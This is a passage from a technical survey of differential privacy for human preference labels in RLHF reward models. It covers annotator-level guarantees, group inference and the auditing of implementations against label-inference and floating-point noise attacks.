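In the reported results on Anthropic-HH at ε = 2, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights trained on synthetic comparisons beat the test set's preferred answers 56.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Training on the real comparisons gave 37.0% with DP-SGD at the same ε, and 38.7% without privacy protection.

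Most of the gain probably comes from the synthetic answers rather than the private preferences. A stronger model, LLaMA-7B-chat, generated the answers, and imitating the preferred ones gave a win rate of 55.2%. DPO then added only 1.3 points. The choice of generating model also made a large difference in a test on another dataset at ε = 4. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model won 86.5% of the time when trained on synthetic answers from a Qwen model, but 51.7% when trained on answers from a Llama model. DP-SGD on the real data gave 54.9%. However, the paper reports that DPPrefSyn still did better in further tests where all methods used the same prompts or the same generating model.

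### Where gradient noise still fits

DPPrefSyn's third step shows one good use of gradient noise. If the text is secret, flipping the label isn't enough, because the gradient still exposes ∇z, so the noise has to cover every direction. This takes far less noise with 20 weights than with 1,024 or 3 billion. Laplace noise could replace Gaussian noise here, since for one step at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ it would be only about 1.5 times as long as the smallest sufficient Gaussian noise.

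Gradient noise also suits labels that aren't a choice from a short list. There are 24 ways to rank four answers, and at ε = 1 randomised response would keep the true ranking only 11% of the time. A written correction has no fixed list of alternatives. For a rating from 1 to 10, though, the device can add noise to the rating itself, so it still needs to randomise only one number.

A trusted party may also do better than randomised response when there are very many comparisons. At ε = 1, flipping labels at random loses as much information as discarding 79% of them, however many there are. When a trusted party adds noise once to the total, the error from that noise shrinks faster than the ordinary sampling error as the number of comparisons grows. If 500 people judge the same two answers, the number who prefer the first has a standard deviation of about 11 from chance variation. Correcting for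 flips adds an error of 21, while Laplace noise from a trusted party adds 1.4.

For a reward model, the result depends on how the trusted party adds the noise. Suppose the feature differences in the running example point in random directions. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 to every batch of 500 would leave the 100,000 comparisons equivalent to only about 690 true labels, compared with 21,000 under randomised response. Chowdhury and colleagues' central method, which adds one random term to the total loss, would leave the equivalent of about 45,000. It would start to outperform randomised response at roughly 33,000 comparisons. In the easy case with a single axis, the same Gaussian noise on every batch would leave the equivalent of about 88,000.

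Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that central noise can leave the leading rate of convergence unchanged. For each pair of answers that people have compared, their method calculates the share who chose the first. It then converts the shares into differences in reward and combines these to find the best answer to each prompt, without using gradients. The expected loss from picking a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of comparisons n, roughly as e^(−n/H), where H is larger when the best answers are only slightly better than the rest. Adding Gaussian noise for (ε, δ)-differential privacy doesn't change H in the limit of large n. The result assumes a linear reward and a fixed set of prompts and answers, so that the number of labels per pair keeps growing. In the running example, the 100,000 comparisons may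 all be different, in which case each share would come from a single label and the noise would overwhelm it.

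## Annotators who give many labels

Hiding each preference label doesn't necessarily hide the person who gave it. Each annotator in the running example judges 200 comparisons, and if many of the comparisons concern the same subject, an observer can combine the answers to learn about the annotator. Randomising each label once and storing the result doesn't prevent this, because the 200 labels answer different questions and each is randomised independently.

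### Pooling one person's labels

Suppose an annotator labels 200 comparisons, each between an answer that favours the policy from the earlier example and one that doesn't. As before, supporters choose the favourable answer 70% of the time and opponents 40%. Randomised response at ε = 1 changes these shares to 59% and 45%. A supporter's recorded labels favour the policy about 118 times out of 200 and an opponent's about 91 times, with a standard deviation of 7 in both cases. An observer who guesses "supporter" whenever the count exceeds 104 is right 98% of the time.

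| Related labels pooled | Correct guesses, true labels | Correct guesses, ε = 1 per label | Correct guesses, ε = 0.1 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 57% | 51% |
| 20 | 92% | 73% | 53% |
| 50 | 99% | 84% | 54% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 98% | 58% |

The observer starts from even odds and knows how each camp usually chooses. In practice, only some of an annotator's comparisons would be relevant to any one belief.

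Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a method that Apple devices use to report emojis and visited websites (*Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, 2023). Each daily report had an ε of 4 for emojis and 8 for websites, with no limit on the total ε. They tried to infer which of five political groups of news sites a simulated user visited most. After 90 reports, the inference was right 91% of the time for strongly partisan users who made a fifth of their visits to news sites. For users who hardly ever visited news sites, it was right 25% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

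Apple states that it discards user identifiers when reports arrive, which would prevent pooling a user's reports but requires users to trust Apple. Gadotti and colleagues suggest an intermediary that shuffles everyone's reports before passing them on. With preference labels, shuffling fails if the server chose the annotator for each comparison, because the comparison then identifies the annotator.

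Adding noise during training can also fail to protect a person. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has a few texts by a person, not necessarily from the training data, and checks whether training raised the probability the model assigns to that person's writing. On a small language model trained on emails, the attack had an AUROC of 88% without differential privacy and 65% with a guarantee of ε = 2 for each email. The attack detects participation rather than opinions, but it also works because many examples from one person share a pattern.

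The Laplace noise in the running example hides an annotator's leaning much better than flipping labels does. If each device adds noise of scale 32 to its gradients, an observer who pools all 200 gradients can tell a supporter from an opponent only 53% of the time. The same noise reduced 100,000 labels to the equivalent of 12 in the easy case.

### The group-privacy rule

A pure guarantee of ε per label gives an annotator with m labels a guarantee of only mε, or 200 in the running example at ε = 1. With a δ above zero, the slack grows too. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the general rule, under which δ becomes

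δ · (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this exceeds 1 once an annotator has 15 labels, and the guarantee then promises nothing.

The rule assumes the worst case, so the real protection can be much stronger. For the device-level Laplace noise, the pure bound gives an annotator-level ε of 200, but a privacy accountant that uses the shape of the noise gives about 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

Randomised response has no such reserve, because it uses its whole allowance on every label. To give an annotator with 200 labels a pure ε of 1, the device must randomise each label at ε = 0.005, and so flip 49.9% of them. The table shows how useful 500 annotators' labels are after this randomisation, for predictions near 50%.

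| Labels per annotator | ε per label | Labels flipped | True labels that all recorded labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 107 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 47.5% | 12 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 49.5% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 49.9% | 0.6 |

Taking more labels from each person makes the result worse, because the value of each label falls with the square of its ε, faster than the number of labels rises. A developer who relies on flipping and wants a pure annotator-level guarantee should take one label from each person. Accepting δ = 10⁻⁶ helps somewhat. By the composition rules, each of the 200 labels could then have an ε of about 0.017, and together they would be worth about 7 true labels.

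### AUP-RLHF

A trusted party that sees the true labels can do better by treating each annotator as a single contributor. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this setting, AUP-RLHF, which trains a linear reward model and protects all of an annotator's labels, but not the texts. Its main procedure comes from *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Asi and Liu, 2023).

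1. Divide the annotators into groups of increasing size and train on one group after another, each time starting from the weights that the previous group produced.
2. At each step, draw a random batch of annotators and average each one's gradients, which leaves one vector per annotator.
3. For each vector, count how many vectors in the batch lie within a distance τ of it, and average these counts. Add Laplace noise to both this score and a threshold of four fifths of the batch. If the score falls below the threshold, stop training.
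4. Remove outliers. Drop an annotator if fewer than half of the batch's vectors lie within 2τ of hers, and keep her if at least two thirds do. In between, keep her with a probability that rises from 0 to 1.
5. Average the remaining vectors, add Gaussian noise proportional to τ divided by the batch size, and update the weights.

The agreement test in step 3 uses half of the total ε, no matter how many steps pass, because the run ends the first time the test fails. The published noise scale is for a score that one annotator can change by at most 1. Replacing an annotator can change the score by almost 2, so a careful developer would double the noise.

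Step 5 allows AUP-RLHF to add less noise. The usual method clips each annotator's average to a length C and adds noise proportional to C, because one person's labels could move their average that far. AUP-RLHF's noise needs to cover a distance of only about τ, because the method drops anyone whose average is far from the others. If all annotators choose in the same way, their averages differ only by chance, and the differences shrink in proportion to 1/√m. In the running example, a single gradient has a length of about 0.5 at the start of training. If the feature differences point in random directions, an average over 200 labels typically lies 0.035 from the common mean.

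The error bounds show the effect of m. Let N be the number of annotators, each with m labels, and d the number of weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most of the order shown for the two methods, and at least of the order in the last row for any method on the hardest problem:

| Method | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Flipping each label at ε/m | d√m/(ε√N) |
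| AUP-RLHF | d/√(mN) + d√d/(ε√m·N) |
| Lower bound for any method | d/√(mN) + √d/(ε√m·N) |

If every annotator gives four times as many labels, the bound doubles for flipping and halves for AUP-RLHF. The privacy term of AUP-RLHF is still d times the lower bound, a gap Zhang and colleagues attribute to their assumption about how widely the comparisons vary.

By these formulas, AUP-RLHF's privacy term is smaller than the flipping bound by a factor of m√N/√d, or 140 in the running example. Part of this advantage comes from holding flipping to a pure guarantee (δ = 0) while allowing AUP-RLHF a δ above zero. If flipping may use the same δ, its ε per label needs to fall only in proportion to 1/√m, so its error no longer grows with m and the factor drops to about 10. Flipping also works without a trusted party.

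The proof uses a τ of at least 5 in the running example, although two annotators' averages can differ by at most 2, so the theorem guarantees no saving at 200 labels per person. A developer can choose a smaller τ without weakening privacy, but then training may stop early.

### When annotators disagree

Suppose annotators fall into two camps whose average gradients are more than 2τ apart, with close agreement within each camp. If the camps are equal in size, each vector has only half the batch nearby, so the score is far below four fifths and training will probably stop. Without the test's noise, training continues only if the smaller camp makes up less than about 11% of the batch. Step 4 then removes that camp, so its preferences have no effect on the reward model. The developer can keep both camps by raising τ, but this also raises the noise.

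Chua and colleagues measured agreement in two text collections, emails grouped by sender and book summaries grouped by book. In most settings, Asi and Liu's method needed less noise than ordinary clipping only if τ was below a tenth of the clipping limit C, but in the data τ was about equal to C. Preference labels might agree more than whole texts do, but Kim and colleagues built their federated method around users who give opposite labels to the same pair of answers.

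When the texts are public, part of the noise reduction doesn't depend on agreement. Flipping some of an annotator's labels changes her average gradient by a sum of the corresponding vectors x, with plus or minus signs, divided by m. The server can calculate a limit on this change from the texts alone. For 200 feature differences in random directions, no set of flips can move the average by more than about 0.10, compared with 1 if the differences all point the same way. The trusted party could therefore reduce the noise about tenfold without testing for agreement or removing anyone. The reduction would be much smaller for comparisons on one narrow subject.

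### Experiments with AUP-RLHF

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on writing positive film reviews, using 2,500 annotators with 10 labels each, and on summarising Reddit posts, using 1,800 annotators with 50 each. They trained the last layer of a small reward model at ε = 3 and ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵, then used that model to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with PPO. They compared the method with flipping, clipping per annotator, and label-level training with the group-privacy rule.

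AUP-RLHF did best on both tasks. For film reviews, it earned a higher reward at the same distance from the original model. For summaries, GPT-4 compared each model's output with the same model's output before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so preference training made the models worse. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF with Gemma won 63%, up from 39% at ε = 3.

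They also report the noise that AUP-RLHF and clipping per annotator would need on the summarisation data:

| ε | AUP-RLHF, 5 labels each | Clipping, 5 labels each | AUP-RLHF, 50 labels each | Clipping, 50 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

According to the paper, AUP-RLHF needs less noise at the same ε and m, but this advantage disappears at ε = 1 when each annotator gives 50 labels. The noise also rises with m, which seems to contradict the error bound. This happens because the total number of labels is fixed, so more labels per annotator means fewer annotators. With a fixed total, it is better to have more annotators who each give fewer labels.

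The annotators in the summarisation test were probably artificial. Kim and colleagues used 144,502 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, which came from only 34 annotators who gave about 4,250 labels each. If Zhang and colleagues formed their 1,800 annotators by dividing up such data, those annotators would resemble one another more than real people do, which favours their method.

Little work on annotator-level privacy for reward models has followed. Jiang and colleagues list it as future work for PrivDPO, and Qi and colleagues leave the protection of individual survey respondents to later research. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites only one user-level method for reward models in its review of earlier methods.

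### Caps, clipping and the number of annotators

Annotators rarely give equal numbers of labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset from 3,603 people, in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. Under the group-privacy rule, the developer must set the noise for the largest contributor. Capping everyone at 26 conversations would therefore reduce the multiplier from 249 to 26, and at least half of the annotators would lose no data.

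The best cap depends on ε. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-2 on emails using the group-privacy rule, a cap of 5 emails per sender worked better than 2 or 10 at ε = 1 and ε = 3, and a cap of 10 worked best at ε = 8. A cap also makes attacks less effective. Kandpal and colleagues tested an attack on artificial users whose texts all shared a phrase, and its AUROC fell from 77% with 100 news articles per user to almost 50% with 5. They added no noise, so the cap offered no formal guarantee.

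Discarding labels may reduce accuracy less than expected for models that predict each person's own choices. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found no significant link between how many annotations a person gave and how well such models predicted that person. This correlation doesn't measure how capping labels per person would affect a reward model shared by everyone.

Clipping per annotator makes a cap on labels unnecessary for privacy. The trusted party averages each person's gradients and clips the average, so the noise is the same for 10 labels as for 200. In Chua and colleagues' tests, using more records per person usually improved this method, with diminishing returns. It slightly outperformed the group-privacy rule in most settings. On emails at ε = 1, for example, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 33.36, against 33.50 for the rule. Clipping per annotator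 is harder to add to existing software than the rule, because the training code must load data by person. It also gives someone with one label as much weight as someone with 200.

The number of labels an annotator gives can itself be sensitive. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) distinguishes guarantees that hide how much data each person holds from guarantees that treat this number as public. In the running example, the server assigns the comparisons, so it already has each annotator's count.

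No cap or clipping limit makes up for having too few people. Asi and Liu's theorem requires at least

8(ln(T/γ) + ln(T/δ))/ε

annotators, where T is the number of steps and γ is the accepted chance that the annotators' averages don't agree. For 200 steps at ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1%, this is 232 people if everyone takes part in every step. The running example's 500 annotators are enough, but the 34 people behind the Reddit comparisons are not, however many labels they give.

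### Facts about a group

Even a perfect annotator-level guarantee lets a developer learn how groups of people choose. Suppose 250 supporters and 250 opponents of a policy have disclosed their views, and each judges the same comparison. A trusted party can publish how many people in each group chose the first answer, adding Laplace noise that gives every annotator a pure ε of 1. The noise changes each group's share by only about 0.6 percentage points.

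Anyone can then apply the result to a person who never took part. If 70% of a policy's supporters and 40% of other people give the supporters' usual answer, and a chatbot user gives it on five similar comparisons, the odds that she supports the policy rise by a factor of (0.7/0.4)⁵, or about 16. An observer who started from even odds would then be 94% certain that she supports it. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this inference because, like Alice the smoker, she wasn't part of the data collection.

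Such inferences can be drawn even from answers to questions that aren't openly political. *RAID* (2025) describes attackers who train a classifier on data from people who have disclosed a trait, then use it to infer that trait in others, for example predicting gender from film ratings. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) notes that even a preference for brewed tea or latte can correlate with private characteristics. Preventing such inferences would require limits on which questions developers ask and how they use the answers.

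## Testing an implementation

A mistake in a system's proof or code can expose annotators' labels even when the documentation states ε = 1. Anyone can check the claim on paper, and testers with access to the system can try to disprove it by attacking the system.

### Reading the claim

The documentation should state what the guarantee hides, from which observer, with what ε and δ over the whole run, and how many uses of each label the calculation counts. Jiang and colleagues give all of this for PrivDPO. Their guarantee hides one preference label from an observer who knows the texts and sees the trained model and its checkpoints. The ε is 0.5 or 1, δ is 0, and each label counts once because training takes a single pass. They also state that the guarantee doesn't cover public preference data the starting model may already have learned from, a possibility they raise because the makers of some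 open models don't fully disclose their training data.

A missing detail can change what ε means. In the running example, "ε = 1" might refer to one use of one label. An annotator with 200 labels, each used in three passes, would then have a pure guarantee of only ε = 600.

### Planting labels

An audit attacks the system and converts the attack's success into a lower bound on ε. For preference labels, it works as follows:

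1. The tester adds comparisons to the training data and sets each one's label by tossing a fair coin.
2. The developer trains as usual.
3. An attacker receives the planted comparisons and whatever the observer would see, such as the recorded gradients or the final model.
4. The attacker guesses the planted labels and may skip any that look uncertain.

The coin tosses are necessary because an attacker can often predict real labels from the texts alone. Wu (2022) argues in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* that label privacy limits only the attacker's advantage over the best such prediction. Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, therefore measure how much the private output improves an attacker's guesses. With random labels, the texts don't help the attacker, so the baseline is exactly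 50%. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) used planted examples with random labels.

Under a pure guarantee, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). A success rate r therefore implies that ε is at least ln(r/(1 − r)). If the attacker guesses 800 of 1,000 planted labels correctly, ε is at least ln 4, or about 1.39.

Some of those guesses may have been lucky. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given level than if each guess were independently correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The tester can therefore reject every ε for which this bound puts the probability of 800 or more correct guesses below 5%. This rules out values below 1.25, including a claimed ε of 1.

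| Correct guesses out of 1,000 | Lower bound on ε before sampling error | Lower bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 550 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 730 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 800 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 950 | 2.94 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 5.8 |

The two-sided 95% interval for 800 correct guesses runs from 77.4% to 82.4%, which corresponds to ε from 1.23 to 1.54. The upper end applies only to this attack, and the true ε could be much higher because a better attack might guess more labels correctly. The last row of the table is for bare gradients, where the sign test recovers every label. No finite ε holds for them, but a test with 1,000 planted labels can't establish a lower bound above 5.8.

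If the guarantee has δ above zero, the probability of a false alarm grows only slightly, by at most 2mδ for m planted labels. For 1,000 labels and δ = 10⁻⁶, the increase is at most 0.002.

### What one training run can show

Earlier audits trained hundreds of models to estimate how often each output occurred, but Steinke and colleagues needed only one. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each planted image in the training data. An attacker who saw all the intermediate weights established that ε was at least 1.8, compared with a proved upper bound of 4. The planted images lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

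*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant of this design in which training uses one random member of each set of K planted examples and the attacker guesses which one. A comparison given a random label already has this form, with K = 2. An attacker who has only the final model can rank the planted examples by the model's loss on them, as in *Detectability without Interference* (2026), and guess only for those with the highest and lowest losses. More planted examples narrow the confidence interval, but *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits of the final model lose power as the number grows.

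Some recent methods audit a model without planting test records in its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) starts from a released model and compares records known to be in the training data with records known to be outside it. The comparison has to correct for other differences between the two sets.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the planted labels with a game after training. For each training example, a coin toss decides whether the attacker sees the true label or one drawn from another model's predictions, and the attacker has to tell which it is. A developer could run this test on a reward model by drawing the replacement labels from an earlier checkpoint. Most of the evidence comes from labels to which the other model gave a low probability, because the replacement for a likely label is often the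 same label. If the other model predicts poorly, the attacker can spot the replacements even when nothing has leaked, and the audit overstates ε.

One study audited several label-privacy methods on CIFAR-10 and on Criteo, a dataset of online advertisements whose labels record whether a user clicked. The table gives the range of measured ε across methods.

| Proved ε | Measured on CIFAR-10 | Measured on Criteo |
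|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.1–2.5 | 1.3–1.6 |
| 10 | 1.9–2.2 | – |
| 8 | – | 1.3–1.5 |
| 4 | – | 1.0–1.3 |
| 2 | – | 0.5–0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4–0.9 | 0.3–0.6 |
| 0.1 | – | 0.06 |

The first row is the best evidence that a failed attack proves little. A model trained on Criteo with no protection looked as private as one with an ε of 1.6. Kalemaj and colleagues attribute the gap between proved and measured values partly to the attack, which saw the final model but no gradients. The proved values may also be too high, and the statistical conversion is loose at large ε. When they audited randomised response on synthetic data, the measured ε closely matched the true one between 1 and 4. Below 1, the audit overestimated ε because it used too few guesses, and adding more fixed this.

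### PrivDPO's attack test

Jiang and colleagues attacked PrivDPO by guessing real labels instead of planted ones. They scored each answer by how much training raised its log-probability, and their baseline was guessing from the base model's log-probabilities. The "memorization advantage" is the improvement over this baseline on training comparisons minus the improvement on unseen ones. The table gives it in percentage points for ordinary DPO and PrivDPO on three datasets.

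| Dataset | Ordinary DPO | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 9.76 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 7.36 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| UltraFeedback | 9.58 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

PrivDPO clearly reduces what this attacker learns, but the test can't confirm its ε. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, a guarantee of ε = 0.5 allows an attacker to guess up to 62% of labels correctly, 12 points above chance. The attacker stayed below that limit in all three cases against ordinary DPO, which has no guarantee. The attacker also used only the final model. Someone who saw PrivDPO's individual gradients at ε = 0.5 could reach 62% by reading the randomised coefficients. Jiang and colleagues call the attack a sanity check, not a worst case.

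### Measuring the noise directly

Guessing works even less well against Laplace noise on every coordinate. In the running example, an attacker who sees one gradient with noise of scale 32 can guess 50.6% of labels correctly. If the developer mistakenly used a scale of 16, the true ε would be 2, but the attacker would guess only 51.2% correctly. An audit would need about 17,000 planted labels to have even a 50% chance of detecting any leak at the correct scale.

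A tester who can run the code can measure the noise scale and the sensitivity directly. The average magnitude of Laplace noise equals its scale, so subtracting a known gradient from one noisy release and averaging the absolute values of the 1,024 remainders gives the scale to within about 3%. To measure sensitivity, the tester turns off the noise and runs the code twice with the same random seed, flipping only the label. The sum of the absolute differences between the two outputs, over all coordinates, is the ℓ1 distance that the noise has to mask.

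The privacy loss from Laplace noise can reach this distance divided by the scale. If the distance is 32 and the scale is 16, ε is at least 2, even if no attack succeeds. The second measurement can't prove that the sensitivity limit always holds, because no tester can try every comparison, but a single value above the limit disproves it. Tests on long texts and on comparisons with extreme margins are the most likely to expose faulty clipping.

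### Faults in the privacy calculation

Flipping a label moves a clipped gradient by up to 2C, so a developer who sets the noise for a distance of C adds too little. The flip test catches this mistake, which is easy to make with standard software. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) note that most libraries, including the widely used Opacus, calculate ε for adding or removing a record. They audited DP-SGD with two versions of a record whose gradients had length C and pointed in opposite directions. In audits of 25,000 training runs each, the measured ε exceeded the value calculated for adding or removing a record and closely matched the value for replacing one.

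They found the same violation in a linear layer trained on a frozen language model's features, which is similar to the reward model in the running example. Planted texts were enough to reveal it there. In a small network they trained from scratch, planted gradients revealed the violation but planted inputs did not, so an audit that plants only comparisons can miss it. The remedy is to calculate ε for replacement or, when the texts are public, to clip ∇z before multiplying it by the label-dependent coefficient.

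Taking several local steps between releases causes a similar error. Suppose a device takes five steps on one comparison before sending the total change, with x of length 1, a learning rate of 1 and all weights starting at zero. Flipping the label changes the total by 3.2x, compared with x after one step. Laplace noise set for a single gradient would give this label an ε 3.2 times the advertised value. The device should clip the total change and set the noise for twice the clipping limit, which covers any number of local steps.

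Some developers quote the ε of a single step as if it covered the whole run. An audit catches this error only if the attacker combines all the releases. Suppose PrivDPO runs for three passes at ε = 1 and draws new randomness each time. An attacker who looks at one pass guesses 73% of the planted labels correctly, which seems to confirm the claim. An attacker who guesses only when all three passes agree guesses about 410 of 1,000 labels and gets 95% of those right. That accuracy corresponds to an ε of 3, the true total, or at least 2.6 after allowing for sampling error.

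### Labels that leak by another path

Noise during preference training doesn't hide the labels if the developer has already fine-tuned the language model to imitate the preferred answers. An observer who sees a fine-tuning gradient can compute the gradient for each answer and check which one matches. Someone with only the fine-tuned model can look for the answer whose probability rose more. A reward model built on this language model's frozen features has the same leak. Jiang and colleagues criticise an earlier private alignment method for fine-tuning on part of its data without protection.

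Their own fine-tuning, which treats both answers equally, uses the loss

−½ [log P(first answer) + log P(second answer)]

If the model is fine-tuned on both answers in each pair, flipping the label does not change the fine-tuning data, and the model still learns the subject matter and format of the answers. The order of the answers must not reveal the label either. Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first, so a developer who processes the two answers in separate steps should shuffle them. An audit that starts with preference training would miss this kind of leak, so the tester has to plant the labels before fine-tuning.

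Tuning and early stopping can also leak labels, because a developer who picks the checkpoint that agrees best with the true validation labels is making a choice that depends on them. An audit will rarely detect this leak, since choosing one of 20 checkpoints reveals at most 4.3 bits about all the labels together. Publishing exact accuracies is riskier, because anyone with the checkpoints and the texts can compute each checkpoint's predictions and use each accuracy as an equation in the unknown labels.

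The developer can validate on public preferences or on labels already randomised by the annotators' devices. A trusted party can also add Laplace noise to the number of correct predictions. With 5,000 validation comparisons and ε = 0.1 per check, the noise in the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, but 20 checks would bring the total to ε = 2.

### Noise from real computers

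The proof of the Laplace mechanism assumes that noise can take any real value. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and ordinary samplers can produce only some of the numbers a computer can store. An observer can subtract each of the two possible gradients from the noisy one. If the sampler could not have produced one of the remainders, the other gradient must be the true one, whatever the value of ε. Ilya Mironov demonstrated this attack on Laplace noise in 2011. A gradient with 1,024 coordinates gives the observer 1,024 chances to find an impossible value.

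In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) extended the attack to Gaussian noise generated by common software. On a noisy count that used the Go programming language's sampler, the attack produced an answer in at least 76% of trials, and at least 99% of those answers were right. They also attacked DP-SGD in Opacus, trying to identify which of two batches had produced a noisy gradient. The attack was right up to 93% of the time at values of ε between 0.1 and 0.68, which should allow at most about 66%. It worked when the differing record had a different label from the rest of its batch, but did no better than chance when the batches were similar. More noise made the attack more successful, because the gaps between floating-point numbers widen as the numbers grow. Opacus's developers proposed a fix after learning of the attack.

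The usual remedy is to round each coordinate to a multiple of a fixed step and add a random whole number of steps, drawn from a discrete Laplace distribution. With a step of 0.001 in the running example, rounding can increase the ℓ1 effect of a flip by about 1, so the noise scale must rise from 32 to 33. Jin and colleagues found that a digit classifier was as accurate with discrete Gaussian noise at this step size as with ordinary Gaussian noise. Mironov's remedy, the snapping mechanism, rounds and truncates the noisy output but loses some privacy and accuracy.

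Discrete samplers can leak the size of the noise through their running time. Some simulate coin tosses until the first success, so larger noise takes longer to draw. Jin and colleagues measured this pattern in two implementations, one from Google. They used it to attack a noisy sum and reported success rates from 69.15% at ε = 1 to 99.65% at higher values. However, an observer who ignored the time and chose whichever of the two possible sums was closer to the noisy result would be right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2). That is 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10, so these results don't show that timing helped.

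Timing attacks are also less effective against a gradient, because the observer sees only the total time for many draws. A device can remove the remaining risk by generating its noise in advance or by making every draw take the same time. The second method added about 10% to the running time in Jin and colleagues' test.
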